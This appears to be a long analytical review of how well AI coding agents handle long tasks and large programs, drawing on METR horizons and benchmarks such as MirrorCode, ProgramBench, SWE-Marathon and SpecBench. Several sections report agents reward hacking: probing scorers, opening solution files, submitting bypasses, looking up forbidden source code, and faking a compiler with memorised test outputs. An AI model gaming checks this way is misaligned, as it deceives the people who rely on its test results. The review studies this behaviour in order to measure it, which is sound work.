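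A constant-hazard model assumes that an agent's risk of failure per unit of time, called the hazard, stays the same throughout a task. Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon (T50) of four hours would succeed on 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and about 6% of 16-hour tasks.

Unlike the logistic curve, the model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. METR publishes both figures, so anyone can check this. The GPT-5 and o3 figures below are METR's, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). (METR has published both 92 and 110 minutes for o3.) The row for Opus 4.6 follows from METR's March analysis.

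| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | just over 1 h | about 3.9 h |

All three 80% horizons are shorter than the theory predicts. The 80% horizons in the original study were also shorter than predicted. They were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter. Agents fail more short tasks, or finish more long ones, than a single constant hazard predicts.

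One likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for a given agent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR. An agent with even odds on every task would succeed in all eight attempts on only one task in 256. Failure therefore depends more on which task the agent gets than on bad luck during the work. When a set mixes easy and hard tasks, the success rate drops early and then levels off, because the agent keeps finishing the ones that suit it.

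The hazard, or risk of failure per minute, may also fall as the work goes on, because an agent that has understood the problem may be past the part where it is most likely to fail. A Weibull curve allows for this. In the Weibull curve that passes through GPT-5's two published horizons, the hazard falls by about a fifth each time the task length doubles. When METR fitted a Weibull curve to its data, the curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve did.

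But some of the mismatch may come from METR's choice of curve. The other reasonable curves in its March analysis lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would go from about a tenth of its 50% horizon to nearly three-tenths, close to Ord's 0.32. The published pairs are therefore fairly weak evidence against a constant hazard. The three-way split in GPT-5's results is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a curve.

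The choice of theory has little effect on the predicted chance of success for a four-hour task, but a large effect for a large project. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its chance of finishing a one-person-month project (160 hours) is 1.6% with a constant hazard and 14% on a logistic curve with β = 1. The two curves agree at 27 hours and diverge beyond that, where evaluators have the fewest tasks to tell them apart. With a constant hazard, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 500 hours to finish person-month projects 80% of the time.

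### Chains of steps and the repair of mistakes

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a wrong one, completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues developed this idea for an agent with a fixed success rate p per step. They calculated the number of steps at which its overall success rate falls below a chosen level s as log(s)/log(p), rounded up. With s at 50%, an agent that is right 99% of the time can manage about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can manage about 693. The second agent's lead on a single-step test is less than one percentage point, which looks like a diminishing return, but it can complete a task about ten times as long. A benchmark of short tasks can therefore stop distinguishing agents just when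 their differences begin to matter for large projects.

However, the calculation treats every mistake as fatal. Programmers often make mistakes, but most take only a minute to fix because the program won't compile or a test fails. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors. It would finish 100 steps 61% of the time, compared with 0.6% without repairs. Much of what looks like accuracy on long tasks may be skill at noticing errors.

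Some evidence suggests that agents have gained this skill. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause. In 12 of its 31 failures, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, though o1's failures were on harder tasks.

An agent can only repair errors it notices, and small tasks end before some errors show up. Suppose that in its second hour on the booking system for the veterinary clinics, the agent decides to store appointment times without a time zone, and all the tests pass. Three weeks later the chain buys a clinic in another time zone, and by then the reminders, the invoices and the staff rota all depend on those times. The constant-hazard model does not account for an error like this, which is harmless at first and becomes harder to fix as more parts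 of the system depend on it.

The model also assumes that each step's risk is independent of earlier steps. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues tested this on an artificial task that required a language model to keep track of a running state. They tested the model at the same turn and with the same history format each time, changing only the number of errors in its earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answer was. Mistakes can therefore make further mistakes more likely even when the history stays the same length. The task was too simple to show how large this effect is for an agent writing software.

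### What short tasks don't predict

Peng and colleagues at Tencent propose a way to separate the reasons agents can fail more on longer tasks. A longer task has more steps that could go wrong, and its steps may be harder. The agent's earlier work may also get in its way, through errors in the code or a long and confusing record of what it has done. A lower score on longer tasks doesn't by itself show which of these caused the failures.

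Their method divides a long task into stages that a computer can check, such as changing how a program stores its data and then updating the code that reads it. The same agent, with the same tools, first attempts each stage separately. Each attempt starts from a checkpoint, a saved state in which all the earlier stages are already correct. Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives the expected success rate for the whole task. The agent then does the whole task from start to finish, living with its own earlier work, and the researchers compare the two rates:

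horizon residual = log(expected success / observed success)

Suppose an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time. Its expected success rate on all four is 0.8^4, or 41%. If it completes all four 41% of the time, the residual is zero and the long task is only a longer task. If it completes them 10% of the time, the residual is log(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4, and the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected from its short-task results. The residual can also be negative, for instance if an agent learns something from the first repair that helps with the third.

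Peng and colleagues did not measure a residual, and none of the studies they reviewed carried out the whole procedure. The closest results come from two benchmarks that tested agents with and without their own earlier work.

Jin and colleagues (2026) built ChainSWE from 304 bugs in 54 software projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each bug started from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Peng and colleagues report that 318 of 663 failures later in the chains were on bugs the same systems had solved from the correct version. Short-task results therefore failed to predict nearly half of those failures. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because an agent that solves a bug once can fail it on another attempt by chance.

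The gap is wider in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark by Deng and colleagues (2026) with 98 milestones from seven codebases. Agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted each milestone from a clean copy, but at most 38% when they worked through the milestones in sequence on one codebase. Ordinary compounding explains part of the drop. If the scores behave like success rates and a milestone works only when three earlier ones do, an 80% success rate per milestone gives that milestone a 41% chance of working.

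Compounding is a less convincing explanation for the benchmark's result on scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, where one agent's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. At 93.2% per milestone, success would fall that far only after about 22 milestones in a row, but the benchmark averages 14 per codebase. The agent's own changes very likely made its later work harder. For agents like these, a project in which each part builds on the last is more than a longer task, and results on separate parts will overestimate performance on the whole project.

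How much they overestimate it depends on the structure of the project. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting two figures for every long task, the number of stages and the length of the longest chain of stages that each depend on the one before. A hundred unrelated renamings have many stages, but their longest chain is one stage. A database change that forces changes in the storage code, then the interface, then the app has four stages in a single chain. Both jobs could take a person the same number of hours and so count as equally long on METR's scale.

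The residual also has weaknesses. Somebody has to decide where each stage begins, and a different division can change the result. Starting an agent at a checkpoint can reveal part of the solution, because it shows the agent how an expert divided up the problem, so some of the measured gap may come from that hint. A positive residual also doesn't identify the cause of the gap. To find it, Peng and colleagues suggest having an agent do the same sequence of work with its full history, with a compressed history, and with periodic fresh starts.

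The results of *SWE-Marathon* show why such an experiment is needed. When an agent's history grows too long for its context window, the scaffold can replace it with a summary. None of the 71 runs in which this happened passed, while 8.9% of the others did. The summaries may have left out something the agent needed, or the runs that lasted long enough to need one may already have been going badly.

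## How large a program can agents write from a full specification?

An evaluator can test an agent on writing a whole program instead of extrapolating from short tasks. The evaluator then has to define what the correct program does for thousands of possible inputs, so whole-program benchmarks often use existing software and treat its behaviour as the specification. By mid-2026, the best agents could rebuild some programs of tens of thousands of lines this way, though not reliably.

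### Rebuilding a program from the outside

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026, has 25 such programs, including Unix utilities, language interpreters and compression tools. The agent receives the documentation, some example tests and the original program. It can't read the program's code, but it can run the program on any input to see the correct output. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or use other people's libraries. Epoch AI points out that the agent has to devise a structure for the entire program because it has no code to translate piece by piece.

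Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and a copy passes a test only if its output matches the original's exactly, error messages included. The agent can run most of these tests at any time. Epoch AI holds back the rest, 34% on average, and scores the finished code in a separate environment without the original program, because an agent could otherwise submit a few lines that forward every input to it. A task counts as solved only when the copy passes every test.

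The gotree toolkit reads and edits phylogenetic trees, which are family trees of species. An agent rebuilding it might feed the original a tree with a missing bracket to see which error message appears, write code that prints the same message, run the visible tests and fix whatever fails. It would have to repeat this process for more than 40 commands. If gotree has the average share of hidden tests, the agent can't see about 680 of its 2,001 tests. The best versions failed only one test, an unusual case in a command for editing date annotations. Few biologists would notice the failure, but MirrorCode's strict rule requires a program to pass every test, so gotree still counts as unsolved.

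Epoch AI estimates that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks for the task, which would cost between $4,000 and $34,000 at the $50 an hour that METR pays its testers. Even the low figure is about 16 times the $251 that Claude Opus 4.7's 14-hour run cost. But the COCOMO formula gives about 62 person-months for an average project of 16,000 lines, while 17 weeks is little more than four person-months. COCOMO is based on older projects, many of them written by teams, which must explain some of the difference. The rest is probably because somebody has already decided what gotree should do, and a programmer who is unsure can run the original to find out.

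### MirrorCode's scores

At release, Opus 4.7 had solved 56% of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

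All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, which raises the averages. In *Import AI 466*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes more detailed results from the MirrorCode paper, in which 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and another four had a run that passed more than 99% of the tests. These counts include a program if any model succeeded on any attempt, so they don't measure how dependably a single agent could rebuild it. Agents had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

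The largest program reported as a success is pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has about 61,000 lines of code. Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 reimplemented it, but The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks. Both can be true if the copy of pkl was nearly perfect, since the paper also describes gotree as successfully reimplemented.

The length of the original program can also be a poor measure of the work of copying it. One target, qsv_select, selects and reorders the columns of a data table and is listed at 87,000 lines. That job can't need more code than an entire configuration language, so the count presumably includes a lot of code that the copy doesn't need.

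A reader's comment under Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objects more broadly that the target programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little architecture. If so, an agent can write one function at a time and never face the difficulties of a large system. The objection fits gotree fairly well. Its commands presumably share the code that reads a tree, but one command can be wrong without breaking the other 40. In the terms of Peng and colleagues, the task has many stages, but its longest chain is short. The objection fits pkl less well, because the parts of a language have to work together. Line count therefore doesn't capture the difference between writing a 16,000-line toolkit and writing a 16,000-line interpreter.

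Stronger models have come out since June, and Epoch AI now tests new ones under different rules. Its leaderboard drops the small programs and uses the 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. An agent gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The original study allowed one billion tokens on all but the large programs and set no time limit, so leaderboard scores can't be compared with the 56%. The new time limit would also have stopped the 19-day run that Epoch AI reported after seven days.

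### Hidden tests and small budgets

Opus 4.7 fully rebuilt none of the programs in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark very similar to MirrorCode. Its 200 programs have a median length of 8,635 lines and range from tools of a few hundred lines to the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. As in MirrorCode, the agent can run the original program but not read its code. The other eight models tested also failed to fully rebuild any program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

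One difference is that ProgramBench agents see none of the tests. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that this makes the benchmark unsolvable, because agents must pass tests they know nothing about. Yang and colleagues had checked all 200 tasks for tests of undocumented options and found none, and an agent can learn any expected output by running the original program. Six days after publication, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task, so "impossible" was too strong. Passing every hidden test is still a strict requirement. An agent with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests, the median number, would pass them all only 46% of the time if the tests were independent. If the agent could see the tests, it could find and fix most of its failures.

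The other difference is how much work the agents did. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task, compared with $251 on gotree. It was allowed 1,000 steps and six hours per task, but it usually stopped long before the limit, after an average of 93 model calls. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls. Perhaps the agents stopped because they had no failing tests to show them that they weren't finished.

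In other studies, the limit itself has determined the score. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on samples from several benchmarks: GPT-5.4 in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code. The table gives the range across the three when each worked alone.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Tokens per run | Tasks fully passed |
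| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RepoZero | A Python package to rebuild in JavaScript, or C interfaces to rebuild in Rust | 0.8–2.4 million | 37–43% |
| NL2Repo | A specification in ordinary language and an empty workspace | 2.2–6.5 million | 35–58% |
| ProgramBench | A program to run and its documentation | 6.1–9.2 million | 0% |

All three benchmarks score the result with tests. On ProgramBench, Codex passed 53.5% of the tests on average, but Claude Code passed 1.8% and Kimi Code 1.5%. Those two agents worked for an average of 39 and 40 minutes, and the limit was 40 minutes in the one ProgramBench task that Li and colleagues describe in detail. Most of the two agents' runs very probably ended before they had a working program. Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.7, and its 1.8% score is almost no evidence of how large a program it can write.

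Li and colleagues also used LoopsBench, in which an agent works through a series of development steps that depend on each other. Across the four benchmarks, the average length of the reference code ranged from 800 to 54,400 lines, depending on the benchmark and difficulty level. LoopsBench tasks involve about 26,800 lines, and running all 112 tasks once costs $11,354, or about $100 per task. Few research groups can afford to repeat that for every new model, so evaluators are tempted to use small samples and short limits.

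### Compilers, cloud software and web shops

The 20 tasks of SWE-Marathon are more varied. In one, an agent rewrites Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, from Go into Rust. In others, it writes a C compiler, builds a working copy of the chat service Slack or speeds up a machine-learning program. Desai and colleagues combine several kinds of check, including hidden tests and speed requirements. For some web products, a second agent also scores the finished site by using its interface, and the product receives the lower of the two scores. Each of 13 pairings of a model and a scaffold attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs.

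Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of failed runs on half of the tasks and choose one main cause for each failure. It could do so for 526 of them.

| Main cause of failure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The submitted code didn't work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its own work poorly | 4.0% |

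The last row understates how often agents checked their work poorly. In 524 of the 526 failures, GPT-5.5 found signs that better testing could have exposed the defect before the agent submitted its work. Any sign of cheating took precedence over other causes, which raises the reward-hacking share.

Nearly a third of the failures were timeouts. The agents had between two and ten hours for work that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and they were not told the limit. Longer limits would probably have let some runs pass, but attempts that used more tokens did not succeed more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by the number of tokens used, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. Stuck agents use a lot of tokens, including one that made 877 identical tool calls in a row.

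Few scores have been published for later models. Doroshenko lists the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 13.0%, fourth among 11 entries. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026), an extension of the benchmark, is more informative. It tested eight models on building copies of 12 business web products, such as the appointment scheduler Calendly and the online shop system Shopify. The agents worked from a detailed written specification and had no original to query. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 74% of the checks on average, GPT-5.5 73% and Claude Opus 4.8 65%. These scores measure checks passed rather than products completed, so they can't be compared with SWE-Marathon's 30%.

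Double bookings like those in the imagined system for veterinary clinics were common in practice. Among 24 copies of Calendly, 16 let two people book the same slot, and 18 offered appointments in the hour skipped when the clocks go forward. In 22 of 24 copies of Shopify, two customers could both buy the last item in stock. Some of the eight models were weak, so these counts don't describe the best agents. The models did better on logging in, where they passed 79% of the checks, than on simultaneous requests (50%) or dates and times (43%).

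Some of the failures were in integration. GPT-5.5's copy of HubSpot, a system for managing customers, passed about 85% of the direct tests but only about 14% of the checks made through the browser. The model had written most of the features, but users couldn't reach them.

### Has the agent seen the program before?

The MirrorCode programs are open source, so their code was very likely in the models' training data. An agent that rebuilt gotree might have been recalling it rather than designing it. Epoch AI screened the models for signs that they had memorised each program. Agents rebuilt several programs with no signs of memorisation and failed on others with such signs. This is decent evidence that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI says it may have contributed.

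A screen can also miss some of what a model has memorized, because two pieces of code can do the same thing while sharing little text. To look for this kind of memorization, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared a model trained on certain code with a version trained without it. Evaluators can't do this with commercial models, because the companies don't release a version trained without gotree.

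Requiring a different programming language also makes memorized code less useful. Yang and colleagues tried this on ProgramBench. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. If the models had mainly been reproducing the original code from memory, all of them should have done worse. But a model could also translate memorized code, and the Opus models might only have done worse because they were weaker in the languages they switched to. MirrorCode's use of Ada similarly makes memorization less useful, because few existing programs are written in it.

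Epoch AI keeps three of its 25 programs private. This prevents developers from training on those tasks in future, but if the programs are open source like the rest, it doesn't remove them from the data models have already been trained on.

### Passing the tests without doing the work

In 13.8% of SWE-Marathon runs, the agent attempted reward hacking at least once, such as by probing the scoring program or opening a file that contained a solution. In 10.2% of runs, it submitted work with a deliberate bypass. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these submissions, so none earned a passing score. Hacks that left no trace would not appear in the count. Rates varied widely between models, with GPT-5.5 submitting a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The benchmark's lead author, posting as rishi desai2, found shortcut-seeking in 3% of 100 later GLM-5.2 runs and no submitted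 exploits.

Agents can cheat more easily when the original source code is available. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, told them not to cheat and had nine AI judges read the records. The judges flagged 20–36% of the tasks for three of the models, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. They disagreed with each other on 40–57% of these models' tasks, so evaluators can't simply allow internet access and remove cheating runs afterwards. MirrorCode relies on isolation instead. Desai and colleagues note that agents had engaged in reward hacking in an earlier version, but when Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded against the current scaffold.

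An agent can also do well on visible tests without attacking anything. To measure this, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, wrote two sets of tests for each of 30 systems, from a data parser of 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or sort records into groups, while a held-out test would do both in one query. The specification already requires such combinations. The measure is

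gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

An agent that passes every visible test and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely and tended to grow with the size of the system. The largest gap was 21 points for systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points for systems over 25,000 lines, where a program passed all the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

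The abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The paper's analysis gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The figure therefore describes bad runs, though the typical gap also grew with size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so the figure is a poor guide to any particular project. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and more rounds of revision didn't reliably close them.

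Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent did hack the tests by submitting a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that writes two database features separately and never makes them work together may just have failed at integration. Both make the test report equally misleading, but they need different remedies. Better security would stop the fake compiler but wouldn't fix the database. The gap grows with program size, as one would expect if integration were the main problem, because the number of possible feature combinations rises much faster than the number of features.

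### What an exact specification leaves out

In MirrorCode and ProgramBench, the original program takes the place of a customer. Yang and colleagues compare querying it to asking a product manager what should happen when a user chooses a certain option. The program is a more dependable source than a product manager, because it produces immediate, consistent output for every input. A clinic's office manager, by contrast, may never have thought about what happens to a booking when a vet falls ill.

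Querying the original program well still takes skill, because the agent has to decide what to try and infer a general rule from the results. Clark considers this skill more important than the coding because it suggests that agents can learn how an unfamiliar system works by experimenting on it. An agent with that ability would be useful for replacing old software that nobody understands any more, which companies pay for.

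Exact matching makes the task harder in one respect, because the agent has to copy the original's quirks and the wording of its error messages, even though a customer would usually accept different wording. But it also restricts the choice of programs to those that print the same output every time, which excludes much of what went wrong in the copies of Calendly and Shopify, such as errors when two requests arrived at once. Even a perfect score covers only the behaviour the tests reach. Yang and colleagues found that their tests ran about 86% of the code in miller, a data-processing tool, and 62% of the code in the PHP interpreter. The developers' own tests had similar coverage.

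The specification also doesn't change during a MirrorCode task. In the gotree task, for example, no user requests a new file format partway through, and the agent never has to discard finished work because the requirements changed. COCOMO includes discarded code in a project's size, so by its measure a MirrorCode task is smaller than a commercial project that ends with the same number of lines. Benchmarks that make an agent change a program repeatedly, such as LoopsBench, are closer to ordinary development.

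MirrorCode also doesn't score how easy the code is to maintain. An agent could write a working copy as one enormous file that no programmer could safely change, and it would get the same score as a well-organised program. On ProgramBench, where agents could choose any structure, they tended to put everything in a single file and write longer functions than the human developers had.

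## Can agents fit their work into a large existing system?

An agent that rebuilds gotree starts with an empty folder. Working programmers more often add to an existing system that other people divided into parts years ago, and their new code has to work with the old code. Making separately written parts run together as one system is called integration.

Parts of a system can pass all their own tests and still fail together because they rely on different assumptions. Suppose the veterinary clinics are in London, and different programmers write the booking and reminder modules. The booking module stores a nine o'clock appointment as "09:00", meaning London time. The reminder module treats the stored time as UTC and texts the owner an hour before that time. The booking tests store 09:00 and check that they read back the same value, and the reminder tests check that an input of 09:00 produces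 a message at 08:00 UTC. Both sets pass, and the system works all winter, when London time is the same as UTC. After the clocks go forward in spring, every reminder arrives just as the appointment begins.

Parts can also be incompatible in how they handle order, timing or errors. If the database is down, a calendar module might return an empty list, which would make the booking page show every slot as free.

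### Modules that hide their decisions

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) presents the classic remedy. In the paper, a module is a part of a program that one person or group is responsible for, and its interface is whatever other programmers need to know to use it. Parnas divided one small program into modules in two ways. The program takes lines of text, makes every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. For example, from "clinic opens early" it also makes "opens early clinic" and "early clinic opens".

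Most programmers would make each step a module, with one each for input, shifting, alphabetising and output, plus one to run the others. These modules all read the same stored text, so the people writing them must know exactly how the computer stores it. Parnas instead made each module hide a design decision. One module stores the lines, and the others call it to get, say, the third letter of the second word of line five, so their programmers don't need to know where that letter is stored. Parnas then listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to change.

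| Change | Modules affected if each step is a module | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Whether all lines stay in memory | all | 1 |
| How characters are packed | all | 1 |
| Whether to store the shifts or only an index of them | 3 | 1 |
| Whether to alphabetise everything at once | at least 2 | 1 |

Hiding decisions also lets people start separate work sooner, because they only have to agree on function names and inputs, not detailed data formats. Parnas based this argument on one example, which a good programmer could write in a week or two, and presented no measurements. The approach also depends on guessing which decisions will change. Parnas admitted to a design error in the improved version, where he had needlessly specified the order of the shifting module's results.

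An interface can hide how a module stores data and still leave the data's meaning unclear. A function that returns "09:00" hides the clinics' database, but the reminders are still late because the function doesn't also return the time zone.

### How often people's work fails to fit

Programmers on a shared codebase usually edit their own copies and then merge their changes. In *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts*, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011) examined past merges in nine open-source systems. For three of them (Git, Perl and the storage system Voldemort), the researchers could also build each merged program and run its tests.

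| Result | Merges | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conflict found | 1,295 | 76% |
| Both people had edited the same lines | 266 | 16% |
| The merged program didn't build | 24 | 1% |
| The merged program built but failed a test | 109 | 6% |

Version-control software detects overlapping edits automatically. It accepted the other 1,428 merges, but 133 of those (9%) then failed to build or failed a test. The paper's text gives this share as 33%, but that is the share of all 399 conflicts that the software missed. Test failures ranged from 3% of merges in Voldemort to 28% in Perl. Conflicts may be more common in other projects, since *BDCI* (2017) cites a study of four projects in which 34–54% of merges had conflicts. All these figures leave out mistakes that no test detects, such as the reminder bug in winter.

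In *Factors Leading to Integration Failures in Global Feature-Oriented Development*, Cataldo and Herbsleb (2011) studied what predicts integration failures in 1,195 features of a car navigation system. The system had 1.5 million lines of code, and 179 engineers in 13 teams worked on it for 32 months. Herbsleb gives the results as odds ratios in his slides *Talking About Concerns* (2011). The odds of an integration failure were about 14 times as high when a feature's developers were in different places. At that ratio, a 5% chance of failure would become 42%. The number of lines changed had no significant effect in the same analysis. The odds were 16–18% lower if the person in charge of the feature came from a part of the system with many connections to other parts.

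In a separate analysis of how features affect each other, the odds nearly tripled with each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of dependencies between features. These are correlations from one company, which may have given its most awkward features to scattered teams. But Herbsleb and Grinter had also found that integration was the hardest part of a project spread over several sites, largely because informal conversation between the sites broke down.

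### Design proposals for very large systems

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) tests agents on systems far bigger than any they have written from scratch. It collects 100 design proposals from 29 open-source projects, including the Python and Java languages and Kubernetes. One Python proposal, for example, calls for a new kind of parser, the component that works out the structure of source code. The smallest systems have just over 50,000 lines of code, and the average is 2.4 million. The average proposal has about 5,000 words and led human developers to change about 5,500 lines in 65 files.

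The agent receives the proposal and the code from before the change, and has six hours to work without internet access. The proposal explains what people want and outlines a design, but it mentions only about 7% of the classes (named units of code) that the developers changed. The agent has to work out the rest by reading the code. Scoring uses new tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the developers' version, and regression tests, which pass on both. The new tests use only the system's public interfaces, so an agent can organise its code differently from the developers.

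The best of 28 model-scaffold pairings completed 14% of the tasks, and the median pairing completed 2%. Claude Opus 5 reached 14% in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. The same model scores 96% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026). That benchmark contains 500 real issues, mostly bugs, from Python projects, and the average solution changes 38 lines.

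In Claude Code, Opus 5 passed 53% of the new tests but failed 27% of the regression tests, which check whether existing features still work. The 27% figure probably overstates the number of separate mistakes, since one error that stops a system from building can make every test fail.

Peng, Wu and colleagues attribute about a third of the failures to problems finding the right code, and just over a quarter to problems editing it. In nearly all the search failures, the agent changed some of the right modules but missed others. Depending on the pairing, agents opened 46–86% of the existing files that the developers had changed. They edited only 37–65%, excluding one pairing that often timed out. Not every omission was a mistake, because a good alternative design might need different files. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a web framework, saw a similar pattern in its own tests of Claude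 Fable 5. Only a quarter of that model's failed runs touched the files that needed the fix, but the model failed too rarely for this to be strong evidence.

*LoLBench* tested how much the search mattered by giving three agents a list of files and a description of the programming interfaces, both taken from the developers' solution.

| Agent | Tasks completed from the proposal alone | With the file list and interfaces |
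| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

Deciding what to change, and where, is therefore a large part of the difficulty. But some of the gain may come from agents using the developers' interfaces to guess the names that the tests expect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. Restricting the tests to public interfaces reduces this problem but may not remove it. Even with the extra help, the best agent failed two-thirds of the tasks.

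### Upgrades from one version to the next

*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) gives agents more of the design. It uses 115 version upgrades from 17 open-source projects in five programming languages. The agent starts with the old version and a "roadmap" of the new one, which typically lists five targets. Each target specifies function names, default values and errors, but not how to write the code. The median upgrade changes about 3,700 lines in 51 files. In one task, the agent has two hours to reproduce an upgrade of Optuna, a tool for tuning machine-learning models. The old and new versions came out 164 days apart.

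Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 39.1% of the upgrades, followed by Opus 4.6 with 32.2% and GPT-5.4 with 29.6%. Success fell as the upgrades got larger, with Claude's rate dropping from 48% on upgrades that touched the fewest files to 19% on those that touched the most. Across all 13 models, agents passed 64% of the targets that involved fixing a bug and 36% of those that called for a new component.

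A Claude model sorted 3,603 failed targets by cause. Weak models often wrote code that didn't build, or left features out. For Opus 4.6, a stronger model, 58% of the failures were code that built but behaved wrongly. The main causes were ordinary defects, misread requirements and integration mistakes called "wiring errors", where the agent connected components incorrectly.

Xu and colleagues also calculated a completion score, the average share of targets passed, weighted by difficulty. Opus 4.7 scored 69% but completed only 39% of whole upgrades, which they interpret as a sign that agents get stuck when combining the parts. The figures don't support this very well. An agent with an independent 69% chance of passing each of five targets would pass all five only 16% of the time, so Opus 4.7 completed more upgrades than its completion score would suggest. It probably did very well on some upgrades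 and badly on others. The tests also ran every target inside the agent's finished system, so some of the failed targets may have been integration failures.

The models in these two benchmarks are no longer the newest. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a November benchmark of 69 tasks, includes Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of the tasks. Fable 5.1 completed 17.8%. Every model failed 16 of the 20 version-upgrade tasks. In those tasks the agent builds the system and then changes it release by release, so the scores also reflect how well it can build on its own earlier code. *LoopsBench* (2026) likewise reports that unfinished work in early parts holds back later ones. Its best agent completed 25% of the tasks.

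Earlier models also did much better at fixing bugs than at building features. In February, *FeatureBench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of SWE-bench but only 11.0% of a set of feature-building tasks. The best models now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, but that doesn't show that they have improved as much at building features.

### Would the maintainers accept the change?

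Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, can reject a change that passes every test. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests from AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They didn't know whether a person or a machine had written each change.

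The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, which shows how much reviewers disagree. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench scores.

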